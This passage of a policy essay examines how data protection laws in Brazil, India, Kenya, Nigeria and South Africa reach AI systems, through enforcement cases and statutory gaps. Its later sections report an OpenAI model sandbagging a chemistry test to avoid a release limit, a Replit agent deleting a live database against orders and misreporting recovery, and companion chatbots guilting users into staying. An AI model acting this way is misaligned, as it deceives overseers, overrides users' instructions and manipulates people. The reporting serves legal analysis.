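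These orders rest on personality rights, which let people control the commercial use of their identity. The orders can directly affect an AI product, since a company barred from offering Singh's voice has to remove or block it. But the claim is strongest for people whose voice or face has commercial value. A schoolteacher whose pupils clone her voice could rely on her right to privacy instead, though few schoolteachers can afford a High Court case.

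India's competition authority has also handled some of the Board's work. In November 2024 it fined Meta ₹213 crore, about $25 million, over the same WhatsApp policy as in Nigeria, and barred WhatsApp from sharing users' data with other Meta companies for advertising for five years. A year later an appeals tribunal kept the fine but lifted the ban, which was the part of the order that could have changed what Meta's advertising models learned.

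### Brazil's fines and urgent orders

Brazil's data protection agency, the ANPD, issued its first fine in July 2023. It fined Telekall Infoservice, a small company that had offered lists of voters' WhatsApp contacts for election campaigns, R$14,400, or about $3,000. Several later sanctions were warnings and corrective orders because they were against public bodies, which the LGPD exempts from fines.

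The R$153.7 million fine against TikTok in August 2026 was more than 10,000 times the size of the first fine. The LGPD caps fines at R$50 million per infraction, so a penalty of that size under the law would have to cover at least four infractions. The announcement was not about a generative model.

In its AI cases, the ANPD has preferred preventive measures. It used them against Meta's AI training, X's use of minors' posts and payments for Worldcoin's iris scans. Its February 2026 order on Grok also demanded immediate change and imposed no penalty.

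These orders suit AI because a model's training is hard to reverse and its outputs can hurt people within hours. A fine imposed years later compensates nobody and may cost a large company less than a delayed product launch. Meta, for example, stopped its training in Brazil in 2024 even though the threatened fine was trivial.

But an urgent order resolves few legal questions. A developer that wants to train on Brazilians' posts today can copy the safeguards Meta promised but cannot know whether they are enough until the agency decides whether Meta's training was lawful.

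### South Africa's fines for ignoring orders

South Africa's Information Regulator issued its first fine in July 2023, charging the government's justice department R5 million (about $270,000). The department had let licenses for its antivirus and monitoring software lapse, and in 2021 it lost about 1,200 files in a ransomware attack. The regulator ordered it to renew the licenses, then fined it when it failed to show that it had done so.

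That sequence is typical of South Africa's law, under which a company usually risks a fine only if it ignores an enforcement notice. An AI developer could release a chatbot that reveals people's addresses, wait for the regulator's notice, fix the fault and pay no administrative fine. This makes the law a weak deterrent, but it also focuses the dispute on correcting the fault, which matters most to someone whose address the chatbot is still giving out.

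In September 2024 the regulator sent such a notice to WhatsApp over its 2021 policy. One of its objections was that WhatsApp gave users in Europe better terms than users in South Africa. Neither case concerned AI, and the regulator does not appear to have issued an order about an AI model. The objection to unequal terms could easily apply to one, though, since Meta made it a longer process for Brazilians than for Europeans to refuse the use of their data for AI training.

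### Power over foreign companies

Judges have been willing to apply these laws to foreign companies. In the Lagos case, the court ruled against Meta even though the company pointed out that it is American and had never advertised an office at the Lagos address the applicants gave. In April 2025, Kenya's High Court accepted jurisdiction over Meta in a constitutional case about violence in Ethiopia. The petitioners want Facebook to change how its algorithms promote hateful posts.

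Collecting money from a company abroad, or getting it to change its software, is harder. Without help from an American court, a Nigerian or Kenyan regulator mostly has to rely on what the company wants in the country, which may be advertising revenue, users or a good reputation.

A company can also put pressure on a regulator by threatening to withdraw services that people depend on. After the Nigerian orders, Meta said it might shut down Facebook and Instagram in the country. ARTICLE 19's *Nigeria's users face a choice of either no rights or no services* (2025), a joint statement with other digital rights groups, called this a direct attack on millions of people's freedom of expression. Many Nigerian shops sell through Instagram and would have struggled to replace it quickly, so the government would have taken much of the blame for their losses.

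Meta, too, would have lost a good deal by leaving Nigeria. The news site Techpoint Africa thought the size of the market made a departure less likely. It expected Meta to appeal instead, as the company had in Europe, because an appeal usually suspends the order. Meta appealed and remained in Nigeria.

A company that sells only a chatbot might find it easier to leave a country, because each answer costs money to produce and users in poorer countries may pay little or nothing. In 2024 Meta switched off AI features in Brazil but kept Facebook and WhatsApp running there. But a country also loses less when a company withdraws a chatbot, as long as other chatbots are available.

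Brazil has shown that a country can also threaten to block a company's service. Its Supreme Court blocked X for more than a month in 2024 until the company obeyed its orders. Nigeria also blocked Twitter in 2021, but there the government ordered the block for political reasons, after Twitter deleted a post by the president. If a privacy regulator asks for a block, a court or another independent body needs to check the request. Otherwise, such requests will give governments an easy excuse for censorship.

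### The AI-related cases compared

The table includes the Nigerian advertising cases because they concern systems that learn from data, although neither involves a generative model. The time to the first order runs from the complaint, lawsuit or start of the inquiry, except for Worldcoin, where it runs from when the regulator noticed the scans.

| Case | Trigger | Legal basis | Time to first order | Outcome | Effect on the AI system |
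|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil: Meta's AI training, 2024 | New privacy policy | No valid legal ground, poor transparency, children's data | 6 days | Suspension lifted for adults after two months | Delayed new training data; no known change to existing models |
| Brazil: X's training of Grok, 2024 | Use of public posts | Children's data, transparency | About 5 months | Ban on using minors' data | Less data from minors in later training |
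| Brazil: Grok's sexualized images, 2026 | Complaints and the ANPD's tests | No legal ground, incompatible purpose, prevention | 28 days | Order to block the images; inspection still open in August | New restrictions, which other countries had also demanded |
| Kenya: Worldcoin, 2022–2026 | Iris scans | No adequate impact assessment, invalid consent | About 3 months | Court ordered deletion; regulator confirmed it | No order about recognition models |
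| Nigeria: commission against Meta, 2023–2025 | Petition about advertising | No express consent, transfers abroad | 17 months | Settlement withdrew the orders | None known |
| Nigeria: six users against Meta, 2026 | Lawsuit about advertising | Constitutional privacy, no legal ground | 254 days | $100,000 and an order to comply | At most, different ads for the applicants |

The Grok case is the only one in which a regulator told a company what its model may not produce. It is also the only one after which users might have noticed a change in a generative model's answers, though the order may not have caused that change.

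### Weak powers or weak capacity

One explanation for this record is the regulators' lack of legal powers. This fits Kenya, where the maximum fine is very small and the High Court has questioned the regulator's power to award compensation. It also fits India until May 2027. In South Africa, a foreign developer could treat a R10 million fine as a minor expense.

The maximum legal fine was a poor predictor of the outcome. If the 2% of revenue in Nigeria's act means worldwide revenue, Meta faced a fine of up to about $3.3 billion. Nigeria's commission demanded roughly a hundredth of that and collected nothing. Brazil got more from Meta by threatening a much smaller penalty.

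A lack of staff, money and technical skill explains more. Brazil's agency has had much the same powers throughout. It acted within days when a short urgent order was enough, but it struggles to finish long proceedings. In Kenya, the woman's complaint against the clinic was number 2,556 for 2023. An office with that many complaints will be tempted to decide them on paper, which may be why it gave neither side a hearing. Ngugi also notes that commentators have doubts about the office's staffing, funding and authority.

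More staff would also help regulators use their powers, since their decisions often fail in court because of bad procedure. The Kenyan award and the Nigerian advertising penalty both failed partly because the regulator had not given the company a proper hearing. The FCCPC had given Meta many opportunities to respond, and it won on the same point.

Meta's bargaining power and the data protection commission's own priorities explain Nigeria's settlement better than a lack of legal power or staff does. The commission had the power to fine Meta, had finished its investigation and had its case ready for judgment. Dosekun told Premium Times that the commission aims "to promote businesses, not to spoil businesses". With that aim, it might have signed the same agreement even with twice the staff.

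Most of the orders in the table demanded consent, notices or deletion, so even full compliance would not have changed the AI system's behavior. Regulators can check those demands from documents, which their staff know how to do. The ANPD went beyond such demands in the Grok case, after its inspectors had tested the model themselves.

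## AI behavior that data protection law does not cover

Even a regulator with plenty of staff and good tests could order only what its law covers. The weaker the connection between an AI system's behavior and an identifiable person, the less data protection law can do about it. The law is strongest on fakes and false statements about a named person and weakest on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves using other software), because an agent can do serious damage without using anyone's personal data.

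### Fakes of a named person

In 2025 scammers took a real video of Martins Vincent Otse, a popular Nigerian influencer, and replaced its soundtrack with a clone of his voice. In the altered video, Otse appeared to promise viewers up to $1,000 a month for joining an online chatting scheme. The scammers were after the viewers' personal information and savings, as Adetokunbo Abiola recounts in allAfrica.

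Otse has a good case under Nigeria's Data Protection Act, since his face and voice are personal data and the scammers had no legal ground for using them. He could also complain about the company whose software cloned his voice, on the same reasoning Brazil's regulator used in the Grok case. But such a complaint protects only Otse's likeness. The viewers, who lost money, could complain only about the misuse of details they had entered. If the scammers had invented a spokesman, the viewers would have lost just as much, and nobody would have had a claim over the face in the video.

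### Manipulation of a user

Companion apps offer chatbots that play a friend or partner. In 2025, Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School examined 1,200 conversations in which users of six of these apps said goodbye. In roughly two out of five, the chatbot tried to keep the user talking, for example by making them feel guilty or mentioning a photograph they would miss. In experiments, such replies made people send more messages, often out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment.

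Data protection law applies to these conversations because they relate to users with accounts. If an app stores the fact that a woman's husband has died and brings it up whenever she tries to log off, it probably breaches the fairness and purpose principles. From May 2027, India's act will also prohibit processing that is likely to harm a child's well-being.

The argument is much weaker if the app sends everyone the same guilt-inducing line, because the app then needs no information about the woman except that she typed "bye". Deleting her data or asking for her consent would not make the line less effective.

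### Unequal treatment of groups

Kenya's Social Health Authority (SHA), which runs the public health insurance scheme, has to set contributions for millions of people who have no payslip. It uses an algorithm to predict a household's income from its living conditions, a method called proxy means testing. The Elephant's *Hiding Behind AI* (2026) describes critically ill people who cannot get treatment because they have not paid what the system calculated.

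An audit by the newsrooms Africa Uncensored and Lighthouse Reports found that the SHA's means-testing tool appears to overcharge more than half of poor households and to underestimate the incomes of wealthier ones. According to iAfrica, it predicted two farmers' incomes at twice the real figure. Mukami, Kirigia and colleagues, who carried out the investigation, report that consultants had warned the government that the algorithm was essentially unfixable. The SHA maintains that the tool is equitable and protects low-income households (Nyambura, 2026, *SHA defends means-testing tool amid scrutiny over healthcare premiums*).

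This pattern of errors is common when a model has too little information. Training usually rewards a small average error, so the model's predictions move toward the middle. Suppose it overestimates the income of a household that earns 12,000 shillings a month by 12,000, and underestimates the income of one that earns 120,000 by the same amount. The errors cancel out, so the model looks accurate on average. But at the scheme's rate of 2.75%, the poorer household pays 660 shillings instead of 330, while the richer one pays 2,970 instead of 3,300.

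Kenya's Data Protection Act offers more help here than against manipulation. A farmer could argue that the predicted income is inaccurate personal data and have it corrected. The regulator could also invoke the 2021 rule against discriminatory effects in automated decisions. The SHA could reply that this rule covers traits such as sex or ethnicity, and that the constitution's list of such traits includes social origin but not income.

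Some objections would remain even if every prediction complied with the act. *Poverty is a social issue not a mathematical problem* (2026) reports that Kenyan officials and other stakeholders were concerned that the method fails to capture local ideas of who is poor. Parliament should decide whether to set health contributions this way at all, because a privacy regulator has no special authority to do so.

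### Dangerous technical help

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal who seemed unable to write working malware alone had used its model Claude to develop ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. He sold it to other criminals for $400 to $1,200.

Ransomware code, like a recipe for toxic gas, is not information about a person, so no data protection duty applies to it. The law applies later, when the ransomware is used against systems that hold personal data, and it mostly affects the victims. If the ransomware locks a hospital's patient records, the hospital may have to notify the regulator and show that its security was adequate. The company whose model helped write the code has no comparable duty to the hospital or its patients.

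Data protection law can make such misuse harder to detect, because a developer has to process users' conversations to find it. In Brazil, Nigeria and probably Kenya, legitimate interest would be a sensible legal ground for this processing. India has no such ground, but section 17(1)(c) of its act relaxes most duties when data is processed to detect offences, and private companies could rely on it too.

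### Deception of overseers

Developers rely on tests to decide whether a model is safe to release, so a model that behaves differently during tests can mislead them. OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research studied this in September 2025. In one test, OpenAI's o3 model had to answer chemistry questions and could find a document stating that the company would not release a model that scored above a certain limit. In its written reasoning, o3 planned to get some answers wrong to stay below that limit.

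Across a range of such tests, o3 took covert actions in about 13% of cases. Further training reduced the rate to 0.4%, but the researchers cautioned that part of the improvement might come from the model recognizing that it was being tested.

The chemistry answers were not about any person, so the accuracy principle did not apply to them. The closest duty in data protection law is to carry out an impact assessment. A Nigerian lender that relies on a developer's misleading test results could in good faith file an inaccurate assessment. The regulator can punish a company that lies to it, but the law has no rule for cases where a company's model produced misleading evidence about itself. Nigeria's requirement to keep monitoring a system after launch could help expose the problem, though only for systems that process personal data.

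### Unauthorized actions by agents

In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit's coding agent and had told it not to change anything without permission. The agent deleted a live database with records on 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies, then wrongly told him that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive apologized and announced a stricter separation between test and live databases.

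Data protection law applies to the executives' records, which were about half of what the agent deleted. Most of these laws treat the accidental loss of personal data as a security breach, so whoever was responsible for those records would have had to protect them. The records on companies fall outside the law in Brazil, Nigeria, Kenya and India, but South Africa's act also protects information about companies.

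If the agent had deleted only source code, none of these duties would have applied, even though it would have disobeyed in the same way. An agent could also place a large order, switch off a factory's alarm or copy itself to another server without breaching anyone's privacy. Older laws on electronic commerce cover a few of these actions. Under section 11 of India's Information Technology Act, for example, a message sent by a system that a person has programmed to run automatically counts as that person's message. This helps a court decide who pays for an unwanted order, but it does not require anyone to limit what the agent can buy.

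The Government of India's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) warn that AI agents may require the government to rethink its approach, and that AI systems might coordinate with one another through covert protocols. The guidelines propose sensible responses, namely monitoring standards, audit trails and human approval at critical decision points, but they are voluntary.

### Other laws that cover some of this behavior

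Brazil's statute on children online, Law 15.211 of 2025, has applied since March 2026 to digital products that children are likely to use. It requires companies to take reasonable measures, from the design stage onward, to keep children away from material such as encouragement of self-harm. If a chatbot gives every teenager the same dangerous dieting advice, the ANPD could object under this statute without showing that the company misused anyone's data, but the statute does not protect adults.

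India's rules on synthetic content also apply whether or not a real person appears in the material. Under amendments of February 2026, platforms must remove AI-generated content within three hours if a court or competent authority flags it, according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026). The definition covers audio and images that seem authentic but excludes routine editing. A fake video of a burning railway station would qualify even if it showed nobody identifiable. The definition does not cover text alone, so the rules would not apply to a chatbot's false written answer. The short deadline also encourages platforms to remove content before checking it, which is a serious risk when a government flags a video that criticizes it.

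Consumer law is probably the best tool against manipulation because it addresses how a company treats its customers. India's 2023 guidelines on dark patterns, meaning designs that trick or pressure people, prohibit using shame or guilt to make someone buy a product or keep a subscription. That describes a companion app that makes paying users feel guilty about cancelling. But India's Consumer Protection Act excludes services provided free of charge, so users of a free chatbot may have no claim. Brazilian courts, by contrast, treat a free online service as a consumer service if the company profits from it indirectly. Brazil's consumer code also makes companies liable for defective services without proof of fault.

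Rules on medical devices can require evidence that a product works before it is used on patients, but it is difficult to get products registered. Abiola reports that screening tools in Nigeria missed more than 1,247 cases of tuberculosis and misclassified 342 high-risk pregnancies, and links diagnostic errors by AI to 186 preventable deaths. The figures come from a preprint, and it is hard to attribute a death to one missed diagnosis. The tools had reached the market as "wellness" apps, not as medical devices. Data protection law could have kept the patients' X-rays confidential, but it would not have required anyone to check how many cases of tuberculosis the software missed.

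Central banks can regulate how lenders treat borrowers. Under the digital lending rules that India's central bank issued in 2025, an app that compares several lenders' loans must treat similar borrowers consistently and may not use deceptive designs to push a particular lender's product. A chatbot that steers hurried customers toward an expensive loan could break these rules even if the customers agree to the loan and their data is correct. A committee of the central bank has also proposed seven principles for AI in finance, which the government's guidelines adapted for other sectors. However, the central bank can regulate only lenders and their partners, not the developer that trained the chatbot.

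None of these laws deals well with the ransomware, the chemistry test or the deleted source code. Criminal law applies to the person who sold the ransomware, but a developer normally commits no crime unless it intended or knew about the misuse. A business that loses its code can sue for breach of contract unless the contract excludes such losses.

### The argument that existing law is enough

India's government made the best-known case for relying on laws like these. The reasoning in its guidelines is roughly as follows:

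1. The government should regulate the uses of AI through the regulators responsible for each sector, and not the underlying technology.
2. Existing laws can already handle many of the risks. The Information Technology Act and the criminal code apply to deepfakes that impersonate people, and the data protection act governs the use of personal data for training without consent.
3. If a law has a gap, Parliament can amend that law. For instance, the ban on prenatal sex selection may need an update because AI models that read radiology images could reveal the sex of a fetus.
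4. While the industry is young, voluntary measures can reduce emerging risks, and regulators can make some of them compulsory later.
5. On the current assessment of the risks, India therefore does not need a separate AI law.

The third premise is the strongest. A specific ban on sex selection is likely to protect people better than a broad AI statute, because doctors already know the law and inspectors already enforce it. The second premise is true, but it concerns many risks, not all of them. The government's own list of the main risks includes loss of control over AI systems, which neither privacy law nor the criminal code was designed to prevent.

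India's voluntary AI guidelines are too weak to cover the AI behavior that data protection law leaves out. The government acknowledged in a later summary, the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), that voluntary frameworks are not legally enforceable and that it is unclear how developers, deployers and users should share liability. A minister confirmed in December 2025 that the guidelines create no independent audits, appeals or oversight bodies, according to Lokmat Times' *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI*. Sinha, in *India's New AI Governance Plan Is Much Ado About Nothing*, objects that this approach leaves even controversial uses, such as facial recognition in public services, largely alone.

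The argument also depends on what the government calls "timely and consistent enforcement", but the Data Protection Board still has no members.

India's government has since abandoned that conclusion. In July 2026 the IT ministry's top official, S. Krishnan, told reporters that the time had probably come to consider separate legislation. The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, went further on 23 October and said the risks had crossed a threshold that calls for a law, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026). EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) reported that he did not explain what had changed his mind.

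Vaishnaw had promised a consultation paper within a month of 8 October. The paper was overdue on 6 December, and the ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). The guidelines had based their conclusion on the risks in 2025, so the change of position is consistent with their reasoning.

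### The argument for a separate statute

Supporters of AI statutes in Africa and Brazil emphasize different harms, but their arguments fit together:

1. AI systems can seriously harm people without misusing personal data.
2. For some of these harms, a remedy afterwards comes too late, so someone has to test the system before people depend on it.
3. Existing laws do not clearly assign this duty when one company develops a model and another deploys it.
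4. Sector regulators cannot solve this alone, because a general-purpose model does not belong to any one sector.
5. A country therefore needs a statute that assigns duties according to what a system might do, whatever data it uses.

Abiola relies mainly on the second premise. He points out that Nigerian banks do not have to audit a fraud model against local patterns of fraud before using it, whereas the European Union requires assessments of high-risk systems before deployment. In *Inside Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill and the fight for accountability*, Monyango focuses more on responsibility and argues that institutions must remain accountable for outcomes in hiring, lending and insurance.

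In 2022, a Brazilian commission of jurists, with law professor Laura Schertel Mendes as rapporteur, prepared the text behind the country's main AI bill. Coalizão Direitos na Rede, an alliance of digital rights groups, has campaigned for a law that protects people affected by AI systems. The consumer bill that a Chamber committee approved in June 2026 would ban AI systems that produce discrimination based on traits such as race, sex or age, according to TeleSíntese. Under that wording, the ANPD would not have to argue about whether a lender had a discriminatory purpose, as it might have to under the LGPD.

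The ransomware and Replit agent cases support the first premise, and the screening tools in Nigeria support the second. Testing before launch is less useful for a chatbot that changes every few weeks, so a statute would also need to require monitoring after launch.

The argument is weakest where it moves from these premises to the conclusion, because a new statute does not supply people to enforce it. Abiola describes a faked recording of the Nigerian politician Atiku Abubakar that spread before the 2023 election and led to investigations but no prosecution. He attributes the lack of prosecution to the absence of a law on lies produced by generative models. Weak enforcement explains it at least as well, since Nigeria already had criminal laws on false information and election offences. Abiola himself considers implementation the remaining problem with Nigeria's AI policy.

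A badly designed AI statute could miss the same behaviors as data protection law. If it imposes duties only on listed uses such as lending or health care, a general coding agent might not qualify as high-risk, even though it could delete important data. Small developers would still bear the cost of compliance, which was the Kenyan senators' objection to their country's bill.

A narrower law would answer much of this objection. It could require developers of the most capable models to test whether the models deceive people or give dangerous help, and require companies that deploy agents to limit the agents' permissions and report serious incidents. India's guidelines already propose a national database where organizations could report AI incidents without the threat of penalties. That protection would encourage honest reports of minor failures, but a company that concealed a serious one should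 still face a penalty.

### Stretching the definition of personal data

Some scholars think data protection law could cover nearly everything without a new statute, because the definition of personal data is so broad. *The law of everything* (Purtova, 2018) bases this view on three trends. Technology is making it possible to identify someone from almost any information. Sensors and software are turning more of the world into data, including the weather and waste water. And as "smart" surroundings react to people, any of this data may relate to a person through its purpose or effect.

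Purtova thinks that if all data can affect people, all data should trigger some protection, so she does not want to narrow the definition of personal data. She worries, though, that the full set of duties would then apply to every use of information, that nobody could comply, and that companies would start to ignore the law. She would drop the distinction between personal and other data and adjust the duties to the situation.

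*Exploring the Tenability of the GDPR Becoming the 'Law of Everything'* (2023) disputes her prediction, arguing that the concept of personal data is broad but not limitless. The European regulators' 2026 draft guidelines support this view with the example of ransomware code, which does not single anyone out while it is still for sale and has no victim.

The debate matters beyond Europe because, as Omotubora and Basu observe in *Next Generation Privacy*, many other countries are rapidly adopting the EU's definition despite the criticism. These countries often have much smaller regulators. Nigeria's commission already investigates few of the organizations it oversees, and if its remit covered every chatbot answer and every action by an AI agent, it would have to ignore nearly all of them. The law would give it little guidance on which cases to choose, so companies could more easily accuse it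 of acting arbitrarily.

Even if a regulator stretched the definition of personal data to include the log of an agent's actions, as data about the user who started the agent, the resulting duties would not stop the agent from taking those actions. The company would have to keep the log secure, correct it and perhaps delete it. Deleting it would destroy the evidence of what the agent did.

### Exemptions for the state

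Data protection law can also fail to apply to behavior that plainly involves personal data, because all five laws relax their rules for the state:

| | What the exemption removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| India, dealing with offences, s. 17(1)(c) | Notice, consent, accuracy, correction, deletion | Mainly security |
| India, state bodies the government names, s. 17(2)(a) | The whole act | Nothing |
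| Brazil, public security and criminal investigation, art. 4 | The LGPD's ordinary rules | Principles and rights, to be set out in a separate law |
| Nigeria, crime and national security, s. 3 | Many duties, including impact assessments | Principles, legal grounds, breach notices |
| Kenya, national security or public interest, s. 51 | Most of the act | Lawful processing, minimal collection, data quality, security |
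| South Africa, national security and crime, s. 6 | The whole act, if other legislation has adequate safeguards | The safeguards in that legislation |

Brazil's Congress does not appear to have passed the separate law on public security, so the police work under general principles with few detailed rules. India's exemption for named bodies is the broadest. The government can grant it on grounds such as public order or the security of the state. ELP's *Government Exemptions and the Balance between Privacy and State Interests* (2026), an analysis by an Indian law firm, points out that the act does not require a time limit or any safeguards. An exempt body need not tell people that it has their data, and the Board could not hear a complaint about that body.

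#### Police

Facial recognition is an example of what these exemptions leave uncovered. In 2022 Delhi Police disclosed that it treated a similarity score above 80% as a positive match. A score of 80% does not mean there is an 80% chance that two pictures show the same person. Suppose the police scan the faces of 100,000 people at demonstrations, ten of whom are wanted. If the system finds nine of the ten and wrongly matches 0.1% of everyone else, or about 100 people, more than nine in ten of its matches are wrong.

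Under a data protection law without exemptions, a regulator could demand an impact assessment that includes these error rates, and an innocent protester could ask the police to delete her picture. If the police in India rely on section 17(1)(c), they will not even have to keep the data accurate. In July 2026, Rahim, a member of parliament, asked the Supreme Court to review Delhi Police's use of the technology (*Writ Petition under Article 32 of the Constitution of India*, 2026). He had to rely on constitutional rights, which courts can enforce against the state even where the data protection act exempts it.

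A petitioner is challenging the exemptions in the Supreme Court, arguing that they permit disproportionate surveillance without objective scrutiny or any way to review it (the law firm Fox Mandal, *Supreme Court Hearing DPDP Act Challenges to RTI*). On 16 February 2026, the court referred the challenges to a larger bench but refused to suspend the act (Jain 2026, *Some Creases To Be Ironed Out*).

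The challenge also concerns section 36, which will let the government demand information from any data fiduciary. This could include a user's conversations with an AI company's chatbot. Rule 23(2) bars the company from telling the user about the demand if disclosure is likely to affect India's sovereignty or security, according to Supreme Court Observer's *Constitutionality of the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023*.

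#### Welfare

India's act treats welfare agencies more strictly than the police. A welfare agency can use personal data to provide benefits without fresh consent if the data is already in a database that the government has approved for this purpose, but it must still keep the data accurate.

A case from the Indian state of Telangana shows why that duty matters. In 2024 Al Jazeera reported that the family of Bismillah Bee, a widow, had lost its subsidized food because a government system had recorded her husband as a car owner. He was a rickshaw puller, and the system had apparently confused him with a man who had a similar name.

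From May 2027, someone in her position could complain to the Board that the agency had used inaccurate data. The right to correction in section 12 might not help her, because it depends on consent, and an agency that took the record from a vehicle register may never have asked for hers. She also could not make an official reconsider the decision, so she might have to apply for the food again even after the agency corrected the record.
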